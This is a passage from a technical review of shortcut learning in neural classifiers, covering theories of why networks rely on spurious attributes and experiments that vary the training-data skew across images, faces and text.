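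The condition on λ seriously limits the theorem. It requires S to approach 1 as the number of inputs grows, so the theorem does not establish what happens at a fixed skew of 0.95 or 0.99. Only the third phase needs the condition. The shortcut weights stop growing when the margin γ reaches ln(S/(1 − S)), the log-odds of the label given the shortcut alone. Beyond that margin, the conflicting examples outweigh the aligned ones, and training would shrink the weights. Letting λ shrink raises this limit enough that the margin does not reach it during training.

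### When the conflicting share stays constant

LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that, for a constant λ, the network eventually learns XOR and keeps the shortcut. They simulated a network of 10 neurons on data with 100 inputs. When λ was large enough, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several neurons learned XOR around step 500. The neurons split into two groups, one with large XOR weights and the other with large shortcut weights. In simulations with 50 neurons, the network classified both groups of examples perfectly when λ was large enough.

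They also solve an idealised version with a single neuron and the smaller terms left out. If the XOR weight starts at w₀, it overtakes the shortcut weight at about

τ = ln(√g/w₀)/(2S(1 − S)g), with g = ln(S/(1 − S)),

where τ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

Qiu and colleagues derive the factor S(1 − S) with a shorter argument that also shows what causes the delay. Suppose the network has learned only the shortcut and its confidence matches the shortcut's accuracy, S. It gives the wrong label a probability of 1 − S on aligned examples and S on conflicting ones. Averaging these over the training data gives the push towards the core feature, S(1 − S) + (1 − S)S = 2S(1 − S). In a network that has learned nothing, the push is ½, so learning the shortcut multiplies it by 4S(1 − S). Half of the remaining push comes from the conflicting examples, however few they are.

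The table applies both formulas, with w₀ = 0.01.

| S | Log-odds from the shortcut alone | Push towards core feature, relative to no shortcut | τ at which XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 59 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.004 | 404 |

If training stopped at τ = 30, a network would have mostly learned the core feature at S = 0.95 but barely begun to at S = 0.99. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar threshold in experiments. The time their networks needed to learn the core feature hardly changed as the skew rose to a certain point, then increased sharply. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly even at S = 0.99. With limited data, slower learning was associated with worse final performance.

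### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives a different account, based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Training that improves a network's output on one photograph also changes its outputs on others. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on photograph x′ changes the output on photograph x. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so the starting network determines the whole course of learning.

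For n training photographs, the kernel is an n × n table of numbers. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output across the photographs, such as "high for women, low for men", that evolve independently of one another. (An eigenfunction is the same kind of pattern defined for all possible inputs.) With a squared-error loss, the part of pattern i that the network has still to learn shrinks as

e^(−η r_i t),

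where r_i is the pattern's eigenvalue and t is time. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

Lim and colleagues work out the eigenvalues for a linear network trained on data that form round clusters. Clusters that hold a larger share of the data produce larger eigenvalues. In skewed data, the aligned examples form the large clusters, so the network first learns the features that point towards them.

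Those features also dominate after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance m from the origin, the final weight on the direction of a cluster with share π has size

πm/(V + πm²),

where V is the average variance within clusters. With S = 0.99, each label has an aligned cluster with a share of 0.495 and a conflicting cluster with a share of 0.005. At m = 1 and V = 0.1, the weights are 0.83 and 0.05. If V is zero, both weights are 1 and the skew has no effect. As in the linear theory of geometric skew, an unequal number of examples matters only because examples vary.

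Lim and colleagues find shortcut reliance even with squared-error loss, which has no preference for large margins. Puli and colleagues attribute the reliance to that preference. Bombari and Mondelli found no reliance in linear regression without a penalty, probably because their linear model could match its targets from the core feature. In the cluster model, no linear function can match the labels exactly, because the labels are ±1 while the inputs vary.

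Lim and colleagues tested the account on real networks by measuring an attribute's availability, which they define as how closely its labels align with the top eigenvectors of the network's kernel. The shortcut's availability rose when they increased its correlation with the true label and when they enlarged the shortcut, a patch in the corner of a digit image. In a pretrained image network, the shortcut label was more available than the true label by 0.018 on Waterbirds and 0.026 on CelebA with squared-error loss. On coloured digits, in a smaller network, the gap was 0.083.

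The photograph results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions. For CelebA, the resulting label was "blond woman" against everyone else, which agrees with the true label for about 99% of people and combines hair colour with gender. The CelebA measurements therefore do not show that gender alone is more available than hair colour.

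### Earlier work on simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Both accounts build on work from before 2021. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. They built images by stacking a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car, or a 1 on a photograph of a truck. Networks trained on these images classified them perfectly. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change the networks' output, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the networks could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

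Both halves of these images always indicated the same label, so the networks could ignore the photographs without losing training accuracy. Shah and colleagues also tried synthetic data in which the simple feature predicted only 95% of labels and several complex ones predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and reached about 95% accuracy on new data, although they reached 100% when the simple feature was absent. They scored at least 98% on the training data, so they had fitted many of the exceptions without learning the complex features.

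*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias rigorously for networks with one hidden layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies the finding. It re-examined the stacked images and found that networks do respond to the photographs, as shown by the top-ranked components of their spectrum. A network can apparently encode a complex feature that has no visible effect on its output.

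*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it more precisely, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens in a very wide network trained with cross-entropy loss on two slightly coupled features of unequal strength. As in the third phase of the XOR theorem, the cause is that examples the network already classifies confidently stop contributing to the gradient.

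Experiments by Pezeshki and colleagues support the idea unevenly. On coloured digits, a standard network scored 23.7% once they reversed the association between colour and label. But a quarter of the labels in that dataset were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour predicted more, so even the best possible classifier for the training data would have used it. CelebA is a better test, because hair colour largely determines the label. There they penalised large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident on aligned examples that they stop influencing training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The penalty may not always help, because Lim and colleagues prove that in a linear network a very strong version of it leads to the same decision boundary as squared-error loss, which can still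 favour the shortcut.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

The theories agree most closely about the start of training. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse a wide two-layer network with squared-error loss, in which both features are simple directions in the input. With balanced labels, the shortcut's early contribution to the output is proportional to its squared length times 2S − 1, and the core feature's to its squared length. The factor 2S − 1 also appears in the XOR analysis, in the products studied by Qiu and colleagues, and in the condition that Fazla and Hashemi derive for the shortcut to come first. Solved for the skew, that condition is

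S > ½(1 + β_c/β_s),

where β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core feature and the shortcut. A shortcut twice as strong as the core feature leads at first if S is above 0.75, and one ten times as strong leads if S is above 0.55.

Theories differ over what makes a network learn one feature before another. LaBonte and Muthukumar attribute it to the number of inputs the network must combine, Yang and colleagues to the feature's size and how little noise it has, and Lim and colleagues to the share of the data that displays it. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how training unfolds, raises the possibility that networks merely favour frequent patterns, and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because in the XOR data the network learns the shortcut first even though the shortcut predicts the label in only a share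 S of the examples and the core feature predicts it in all of them.

The choice of optimiser also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that learns features at more even rates, on images of digits with a single pixel as the shortcut. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the digit, which was the dominant feature, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

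The accounts also diverge on the end of training. In the XOR simulations, enough training eventually brings in the core feature at moderate skew. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make the outcome depend on the number of examples instead. They treat a network as a compressor that picks the feature with the lowest total cost, which is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to correct its errors. If the core feature determines the label, relying on the shortcut costs H(S) extra bits per example, where H(S) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the shortcut is known. The core feature becomes worthwhile when the number of examples exceeds

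(extra bits to describe the core rule)/H(S).

If the core rule takes 10,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut, the theory predicts that a network will switch to the core rule at about 21,000 examples when S = 0.9 and 124,000 when S = 0.99. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on modified coloured digits switched features in the order the theory predicts. The theory also implies that more data can do harm by making complicated shortcuts, such as a large set of watermarks, worth learning.

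### Predictions an auditor could test

The theory's most direct prediction is that a network relies on the shortcut early in training. Fazla and Hashemi split Waterbirds images into bird and background and tracked a network's output on them. The response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird. Yang and colleagues found that colour almost entirely determined the output during the first two passes through a set of coloured digits. An auditor could make the same check with copies of the model saved early in training, or with the data and the means to retrain it. The finished model alone does not record the order in which it learned its features.

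Early training can also give a misleading picture of which attribute a network will rely on. Qiu and colleagues constructed features that a network learns in stages, so that the shortcut and the core feature develop together, and methods that look for an early shortcut failed on them. In another case, Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds and trained a network from scratch. The network first labeled every bird a landbird, the more common label. Early on, the background label was less available than the true label and the network learned it more slowly, but the final predictions matched the background label more closely than the true one.

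The order of learning also depends on the network's earlier training. In another test by Lim and colleagues, 95% of the cats in the training photographs were dark and 95% of the dogs were light. A network trained from scratch relied on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes cats and dogs, relied more on the animal. An auditor who retrains a model to observe the early stages of training therefore needs to start from the same pretrained weights as the developer.

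Theory also predicts that the network retains the shortcut after learning the core feature. Qiu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layer to predict the shortcut. At a skew of about 0.6, the network gradually lost the shortcut as it learned the core feature, but at high skew it kept the shortcut however long training continued. A probe that detects gender in a hair-colour classifier may therefore be detecting a feature that the network learned early and now uses much less.

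## Experiments that vary the skew and the competing attribute

The theories predict that classifiers rely more on a shortcut as the skew rises, and that how much they rely on it also depends on how strong or simple the shortcut is. Researchers have tested this by training classifiers on the same pair of attributes at several skews. They have also set the skew to 1, so that both attributes predict the label equally well, to see which one the classifier learns.

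### Raising the skew in medical images

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) used three sets of images. For handwritten digits, the target was 0–4 against 5–9 and the shortcut was thin or thick strokes. For chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection, the target was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the shortcut was the patient's sex. For retinal scans, the target was drusen (small deposits under the retina) and the shortcut was an artificial one, made by filtering out a narrow band of spatial frequencies.

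In the main comparison, 95% of the training images were aligned and each attribute was evenly split, so S was 0.95. The researchers tested the networks on an inverted set, in which 95% of the images were conflicting. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing.

Each network reduced an image to four numbers and predicted the target from two of them and the shortcut from the other two. Müller and Berens compared ordinary training with several corrections. Rebalancing repeats the rare images until all four groups are equally common. Adversarial training adds a second classifier, which is trained to predict the shortcut from the network's activations, while the network is trained to make that prediction impossible. Two other methods, distance correlation and a mutual-information estimator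 called MINE, measure the statistical dependence between the two pairs of numbers so that training can reduce it. The table gives the AUROC on the inverted test, in per cent.

| Training method (S = 0.95) | Digits | Pleural effusion | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversarial training | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
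| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| MINE | 98 | 85 | 97 |

The uncorrected X-ray network did slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 46%, but it still used a good deal of evidence about the disease as well as the patient's sex. A classifier that recognised sex perfectly and used nothing else would have an AUROC of about 5% on this test, because sex predicts the wrong label in 95% of the images.

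Ordinary tests would not have revealed much of the problem. The original retina test set contains no filtered images, and the uncorrected network scored 99% on it. The X-ray network scored 79% both on the original test set and on one with no association between sex and disease. Only the inverted test, or a comparison with a rebalanced network, which scored 88%, revealed the problem.

Rebalancing recovered most of the lost performance even though it only duplicated existing images. The proportions in the training data therefore caused much of the loss, as in the duplication experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues. On the retinal scans, rebalancing alone scored eight points below the best method.

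Rebalancing also made the digit network rely less on its shortcut, stroke thickness, but an auditor who probed the activations would have found slightly more of the shortcut than before. Müller and Berens tested whether the two numbers meant for the target also contained stroke thickness by predicting it for each test image from the image's 30 nearest neighbours. The predictions were 80% accurate in the uncorrected network and 84% accurate after rebalancing, although the AUROC on the inverted test had risen from 88% to 97%.

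### Where the medical curves bend

Müller and Berens then repeated the training at other skews up to 98%. For each correction, they report the gain in AUROC points over the uncorrected network on the inverted test. For the digits, no correction gained much at skews up to 85%. At 95% most gained 5 to 10 points, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30. For the retinal scans, gains appeared at about 90% to 93% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%.

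Because AUROC cannot exceed 100%, a gain of at least 25 points at 98% skew means that the uncorrected digit network scored 75% or less. It scored 88% at 95% skew, so three more points of skew lowered its AUROC by at least 13 points. The curve falls more steeply near the end and shows no sign of levelling off, since even the retinal network still scored far above the 5% that a pure shortcut rule would score.

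A bend like this could come from the percentage scale, which compresses differences near 100%. The log-odds of the skew S, ln(S/(1 − S)), correct for this. They rise by 0.89 between skews of 70% and 85%, and by 0.95 between 95% and 98%. Only the second increase had a large effect on the digit results, though the two are nearly equal.

Reliance itself may not jump suddenly at the bend. AUROC changes only when a negative example's score rises above a positive one's. If the core feature separates the classes widely, the weight on the shortcut can grow for some time without changing AUROC. The linear theory also allows reliance to grow without causing errors.

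On the X-rays, by contrast, several corrections helped at skews of only 70% to 85%, although sex was the hardest of the three shortcuts for the networks to recognise. A likely reason is that pleural effusion is also hard to recognise, and a noisy core feature makes the shortcut useful even at moderate skew. Even the best networks reached only 88% on the test set without an association.

### Raising the skew in CelebA

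*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) varied the skew in CelebA while keeping the number of training images fixed. The target was high cheekbones and the shortcut was gender. The paper defines skew as the share of people with the target attribute who belong to the more common gender, so a skew of 0.9 means one gender makes up 90% of the people with high cheekbones. Unlike S, this measure leaves out people without high cheekbones.

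The researchers trained a network that had been pretrained on ImageNet. They measured the gap between men and women in the false negative rate, which is the share of people with high cheekbones that the classifier misses. They also measured how much the classifier's scores differed between men and women with the same label. Average precision is a measure of overall accuracy.

| Skew | Average precision (%) | Gap in false negative rate (points) | Divergence of scores |
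|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.1 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 94.8 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 94.1 | 31.3 | 1.7 |

The gap grew by 12.6 points in the first step and 11.7 in the second. This is nearly linear, but three points are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and the experiment did not reach the skews at which the digits and retinal scans showed their largest effects. The divergence of scores grew faster in the second step than in the first. Overall precision fell by only one point across the whole range, so a developer monitoring only that figure could have missed the growing gap.

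A gap of seven points remained at a skew of 0.5, where equal numbers of men and women had high cheekbones, so the measure does not capture everything that contributes to the gap. Men and women may have been unevenly represented among people without high cheekbones, which would still associate gender with the label, or cheekbones may be harder to see in one group.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried to correct the classifier with generated faces, adding pairs that differed in gender but kept the same target label. This made little difference here, with gaps of 6.6, 19.4 and 32.9 points, all within the margin of error of the uncorrected results. The generator had learned from the same skewed photographs, and at 0.9 it had seen few examples of the combinations it needed to generate.

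### Contests between two facial attributes

At a skew of 1, both attributes predict the label equally well in the training data, so which one the classifier relies on depends on the attributes and the learner. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with pairs of CelebA attributes. They trained a network to distinguish images that had both attributes from an equal number that had neither, then tested it on a set with all four combinations in equal numbers. They repeated the experiment with the association reversed, and counted one attribute as easier to learn only if the network relied on it more both times.

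Classifiers relied on gender over 18 of the 20 competing attributes, including blond hair, but not over glasses or hats. They relied on being young over only four. This fits Nam and colleagues' finding that classifiers use colour as a shortcut for digits but don't use digits as a shortcut for colour. It also suggests why gender so often acts as a shortcut in CelebA, although the experiments only rank the attributes and don't show how much skew is needed before gender affects a hair-colour classifier.

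### Feature strength in text

A 2026 study ran the same kind of contest with text, on a much larger scale. It used 37 attributes with two values each. Some concerned the surface of a passage, such as whether it was in Spanish or English, or whether it was in capitals. Others concerned its content, such as whether it contained a false claim or harmful advice. For each of the 663 workable pairs of attributes, one language model wrote passages with all four combinations of values, and another checked that they had the intended values.

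For the pair "code" and "language", one training set consisted of Spanish code and English prose, and the reversed set consisted of English code and Spanish prose. Each of the 663 pairs had two such training sets, which made 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. Fine-tuning adjusted all the model's weights until it gave the right label, while linear probes predicted the label from the unchanged model's activations, averaged over the passage.

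The researchers then tested each classifier on the two combinations missing from its training data. If a classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code, it has learned the language. They measured its preference for attribute A over attribute B by the average log-odds on the missing combinations, and found that one number per attribute was enough to predict this preference approximately:

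preference for A over B ≈ s_A − s_B.

They call s the feature strength. It works like an Elo rating in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. They tested this by estimating the strengths with one pair of features left out, then predicting the winner of that pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

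Language and leetspeak (spelling that replaces letters with digits) were among the strongest attributes. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. A lie detector trained on false passages that happen to be less emotional than the true ones will probably learn to recognise emotional tone. In one test, a fine-tuned model classified a passage by its tone even when every sentence in it was false.

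For probes, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Suppose attribute A shifts a passage's average activation by +u or −u from a baseline, and attribute B shifts it by +v or −v. The two classes in the training data then lie at u + v and −(u + v), and a simple probe scores passages along the direction u + v. A passage with A present and B absent lies at u − v, so its score is

(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

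The probe relies on whichever attribute shifts the activations further, and an attribute's strength is the squared length of its shift. The measured strengths fit this calculation well. The calculation does not apply to fine-tuning, which changes the activations themselves, and the attribute rankings from probing and fine-tuning agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). Probing a model for its strongest attribute is therefore an uncertain way to predict what a fine-tuned version will learn.

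### What changes the winner of a text contest

Naming the intended attribute in the prompt, for example by telling a fine-tuned model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained, usually moved the model's preference towards that attribute. This included most cases where the model had favoured the competing attribute. For some of the strongest attributes, however, naming them weakened the model's preference for them. Naming the attribute hardly changed the probes' preferences, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced its activations. In Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, naming the attribute worked even when that attribute was lying.

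Rewriting passages to make the losing attribute more obvious, for instance by making every sentence a blatant lie, had a similar effect. It moved fine-tuned models towards that attribute by 3.7 nats on average (each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7) and reversed 58% of the closest contests. It moved probes by only 0.22 nats and reversed one contest out of 663.

Assigning each attribute a single strength does not explain every result. After fine-tuning to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, the model classified test passages by mood. When the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy, it classified them by confidence. When the two attributes had similar strength, the fine-tuned model gave the same label to nearly every test passage in about 40% of training runs, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which attribute it used.

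The researchers designed the experiments but left most of the execution to AI, read only a sample of the passages and did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about how they generated the passages. The ranking is probably the most reliable result, because it stayed largely the same after changes to the answer labels, the prompt format and the model. The exceptions and the effects of intensity had fewer checks.

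### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that natural data usually mix. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They constructed data in which they could set each one independently. Every example has a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c, which they embed in an input of 100 numbers:

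x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c.

Here w_s and w_c are random vectors of length 1. The scales α_s and α_c control availability, since a larger α makes a feature occupy more of the input without making it more informative.

Neither feature is perfectly predictive in these data, so some reliance on the shortcut is correct. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that classifier's reliance, on a scale from −1 to 1.

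The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive but had a larger scale, the networks relied more on the shortcut. When the scale was large enough, they did so even if the shortcut was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with nonlinear neurons than in otherwise identical linear ones. But linear models can also rely on shortcuts, as Puli and colleagues' experiment with a large-scale shortcut showed.

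The preference for large features also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, to predict a label from images of a circle and a square, whose colours each indicated the label. The network relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's.

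Their theory gives a rule for the trade-off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. Let μ be the distance of a feature's average value from zero, in standard deviations, which increases with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature if

α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c.

Predictivities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60 correspond to μ = 1.28, 1.04 and 0.25. To outweigh a core feature with a predictivity of 0.90, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 would need 1.24 times the core feature's scale, and one with a predictivity of 0.60 would need about five times. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the analysed quantity, so the derivation supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

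Hermann and colleagues also varied predictivity in natural photographs. They trained networks on 1,200 Waterbirds images, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 while raising the background's. Accuracy rose on aligned images and fell sharply on conflicting ones, while the best possible classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The same happened in CelebA when the target was "attractive" and the shortcut was smiling. These results add to the evidence that reliance on the shortcut rises with the skew, and show that it rises faster than is optimal.

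Changing the availability of the background altered how much networks relied on it, even when its predictivity stayed the same. Networks did better on conflicting images when the birds were larger, when parts of the background were missing or when the background was grey. A developer can therefore reduce reliance without changing the counts in the training data, and two datasets with identical counts can produce different degrees of reliance. The comparison needs a measure of availability that does not depend on the skew, so the measure used by Lim and colleagues is unsuitable.

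Natural images may also contain several shortcuts at once. *MiMu* (2025) describes training networks on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine categories, with backgrounds and added watermarks as shortcuts. The networks relied on the two shortcuts to different degrees. When both were present, performance on images with misleading cues was often between the results for each shortcut alone, so adding the separate effects would have overstated the harm.

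### Architecture and pretraining

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) trained three kinds of network on images that each contained a white square of 4 × 4 pixels, whose position revealed the image's class. The first was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The second was a multilayer perceptron, which connects every pixel to every neuron in its first layer. The third was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to combine. They tested the networks on images with and without the square.

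The experiments used four collections of small images: two of digits, one of clothing and CIFAR-10. With the shortcut square present, all the networks had almost perfect accuracy. Without it, transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least, with perceptrons in between. The losses grew with longer training and higher learning rates. In the XOR simulations at moderate skew, however, longer training eventually led the models to use the core feature. They could learn it from examples that conflicted with the shortcut, and a perfect shortcut leaves no such examples.

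The ranking may depend on the kind of shortcut. A convolutional filter responds to a white square in the same way wherever it lies, so a convolutional network may be poorly suited to using a shortcut based on position. Removing the square also differs from reversing its position, because images without the square may look unlike anything in training. This may cause part of the drop in accuracy, and the test cannot separate that part from the effect of relying on the square's position.

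In a follow-up, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added shortcuts based on brightness. Convolutional networks with low learning rates again resisted the shortcuts best. Transformers without positional encodings, which indicate where each patch lies, made almost no use of the images' real content. Without these encodings, a transformer receives the patches as an unordered collection, so shapes are hard to recognise but a brighter patch is easy to detect. The architecture may thus increase reliance on shortcuts by making the core feature less available, without any particular bias towards shortcuts.

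Pretraining also affects availability. Hermann and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, froze it and trained only a new last layer on the Waterbirds images. Its predictions still depended on the size and clarity of the background, but they conclude that pretraining helped, perhaps because the network had already learned to ignore some of this variation. The comparison does not isolate pretraining, because the pretrained network was also larger than the one trained from scratch and had far fewer trainable weights.

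### How far the skew predicts reliance

In experiments that fix the pair of attributes and the training method, more skew increases reliance on the shortcut or leaves it unchanged. But the amount of reliance at a given skew varies with the images and the attributes. At a skew of 0.95, Müller and Berens's uncorrected networks scored 88%, 74% and 46% on inverted tests, so an auditor who knew only the skew could not have said which of them would fail.

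The number of conflicting examples may matter as much as their share. In the text study, the researchers added passages in which the two attributes disagreed and labelled them by the weaker attribute. For both probes and fine-tuning, the effect depended on the number of added passages, not on their share of the data. Marty and colleagues' compression theory gives a similar result. In the earlier example, the training set a network needs grows about sixfold between S = 0.9 and S = 0.99, while the number of conflicting examples in it changes much less, from about 2,100 to 1,200.

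The share still matters in some settings. Nagarajan and colleagues' copying experiment changed only the share, and the networks became less robust. The results may differ because those networks learned from scratch, whereas the text classifiers started from a language model that already encoded both attributes. In either case, a report of the skew is more useful if it also gives the size of the training set.

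The kind of counterexample also matters. The researchers working on text added one of the two conflicting groups to the training data and left the other out, as if a hair-colour dataset contained blond men but no dark-haired women. This moved nearly every classifier towards the intended attribute, and in 69% of cases the classifier also handled the missing group correctly. Classifiers usually failed on that group when the shortcut was stronger than the intended attribute by more than about 12.7 nats, and most of these failures involved intended attributes such as lying.

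Someone who suspects a particular shortcut could measure its strength in advance by training a classifier on fully skewed data and testing it on the missing combinations. The result should transfer between language models better for probes than for fine-tuning. The rankings on Qwen3-1.7B had rank correlations with those on four other language models of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. The order can also change in larger models, as harmfulness became a much stronger competitor when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B. For image classifiers, the test should start from the same pretrained weights as the real system, since pretraining changed which attribute Lim and colleagues' cat and dog classifier relied on.

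## Experiments that search for an unknown attribute with a generative model

In all the experiments so far, the researchers chose the shortcut in advance. Someone auditing a finished hair-colour classifier may not know which attribute to suspect, and may have no labelled photographs to test a suspicion. Li and Xu therefore proposed a method that starts from the classifier and searches for the change to an image that most alters the classifier's output. A person then looks at the changed images and names the attribute.

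In unknown biased attribute discovery, an auditor supplies a classifier and, optionally, a list of attributes already known to affect it. The method should return an attribute for which the classifier fails the counterfactual test, excluding the target and anything on that list.

### How the search works

The method needs an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code z, into a realistic image. The set of all possible codes is the latent space. Image-editing researchers had found that a flat boundary in this space can separate images with an attribute from images without it. Moving a code at right angles to the boundary gradually changes the attribute, for example from a young face to an old one. Li and Xu represent an attribute by this direction, so they search for an unknown attribute by searching for a direction w_b.

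The search begins with a random direction. The method draws a random code, takes N evenly spaced steps α₁, …, α_N along the direction, and has the generator G produce an image at each step:

I_i = G(z + α_i w_b/|w_b|).

The classifier then gives each image a probability p_i of having the target attribute. If the output changes a lot along the sequence, the direction corresponds to something the classifier responds to. The total-variation loss turns this into a quantity to minimise:

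L_V = −log [ (1/(N − 1)) Σ |p_{i+1} − p_i| ].

Large differences between neighbouring images make the sum large and the loss small. Gradient descent adjusts the direction and the position of its boundary while the generator and the classifier stay fixed. The auditor must be able to calculate gradients through the classifier but does not need its training data.

Used alone, this loss would often lead to the target itself, since nothing should change a hair-colour classifier's output more than changing the hair colour. Li and Xu therefore add an orthogonality penalty:

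L_⊥ = w_b·w_t + Σ_k w_b·w_k.

Here w_t is the direction of the target and the w_k are the directions of the known attributes. The auditor must first estimate all of these from labelled images. The full loss is L_V + λL_⊥, with λ = 10 for simple images and 100 for faces. As written, the formula would reward a direction opposite to the target, because it does not take the absolute value of the products. The directions Li and Xu report are nearly perpendicular to the target's, so their program presumably penalises the size of the products.

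### The skew experiment on SmallNORB

Li and Xu tested the method on known shortcuts in two collections of simple images. SmallNORB contains photographs of toys with four annotated attributes, including category, lighting and viewing angle. dSprites contains drawn shapes with five, including size and position. For each ordered pair of attributes, they made the first the target and the second the shortcut, and trained a classifier at S = 0.9. They ran the search with five types of generator, each with a 10-dimensional latent space and trained on balanced images. SmallNORB's 12 ordered pairs and the five generators make 60 settings.

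The first score is |cos(ŵ_b, w_b)|, the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction found and the true direction of the shortcut. It is 1 if the two coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The second score, |cos(ŵ_b, w_t)|, compares the direction found with the target's direction in the same way and should be low. Li and Xu's main score, Δcos, is the first minus the second.

The experiments compared the method with two others that choose a direction from a ready-made set. One uses the axes of the latent space, and the other uses the Hessian Penalty, a technique for finding directions that affect the image independently. Both discard the direction closest to the target and then choose the remaining direction along which the classifier's output changes most.

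Li and Xu then repeated the SmallNORB experiment at other skews. The table gives the averages and, where shown, the standard deviations.

| S | Cosine with shortcut | Cosine with target | Δcos | Axes: cosine with shortcut | Hessian Penalty: cosine with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 ± 0.22 | 0.23 ± 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.10 ± 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.21 | 0.24 ± 0.16 |
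| 0.95 | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.10 ± 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 ± 0.22 | 0.25 ± 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 ± 0.19 | 0.11 ± 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 ± 0.23 | 0.21 ± 0.17 |

Li and Xu conclude that higher skew makes the shortcut easier to discover. Their only evidence is a 0.02 increase in their method's average score between S = 0.95 and S = 0.99. If the 60 settings are independent, each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so the increase could easily be noise. The Hessian Penalty's score fell by 0.04 over the same range, and neither baseline shows a steady trend. The experiment also has no classifier trained at S = 0.5, which would have shown how the method scores when there is no shortcut.

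### Comparing the scores with chance

Li and Xu do not compare their scores with chance, but a separate calculation can partly replace the missing control. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction has an expected absolute cosine with any fixed direction of

Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d + 1)/2)),

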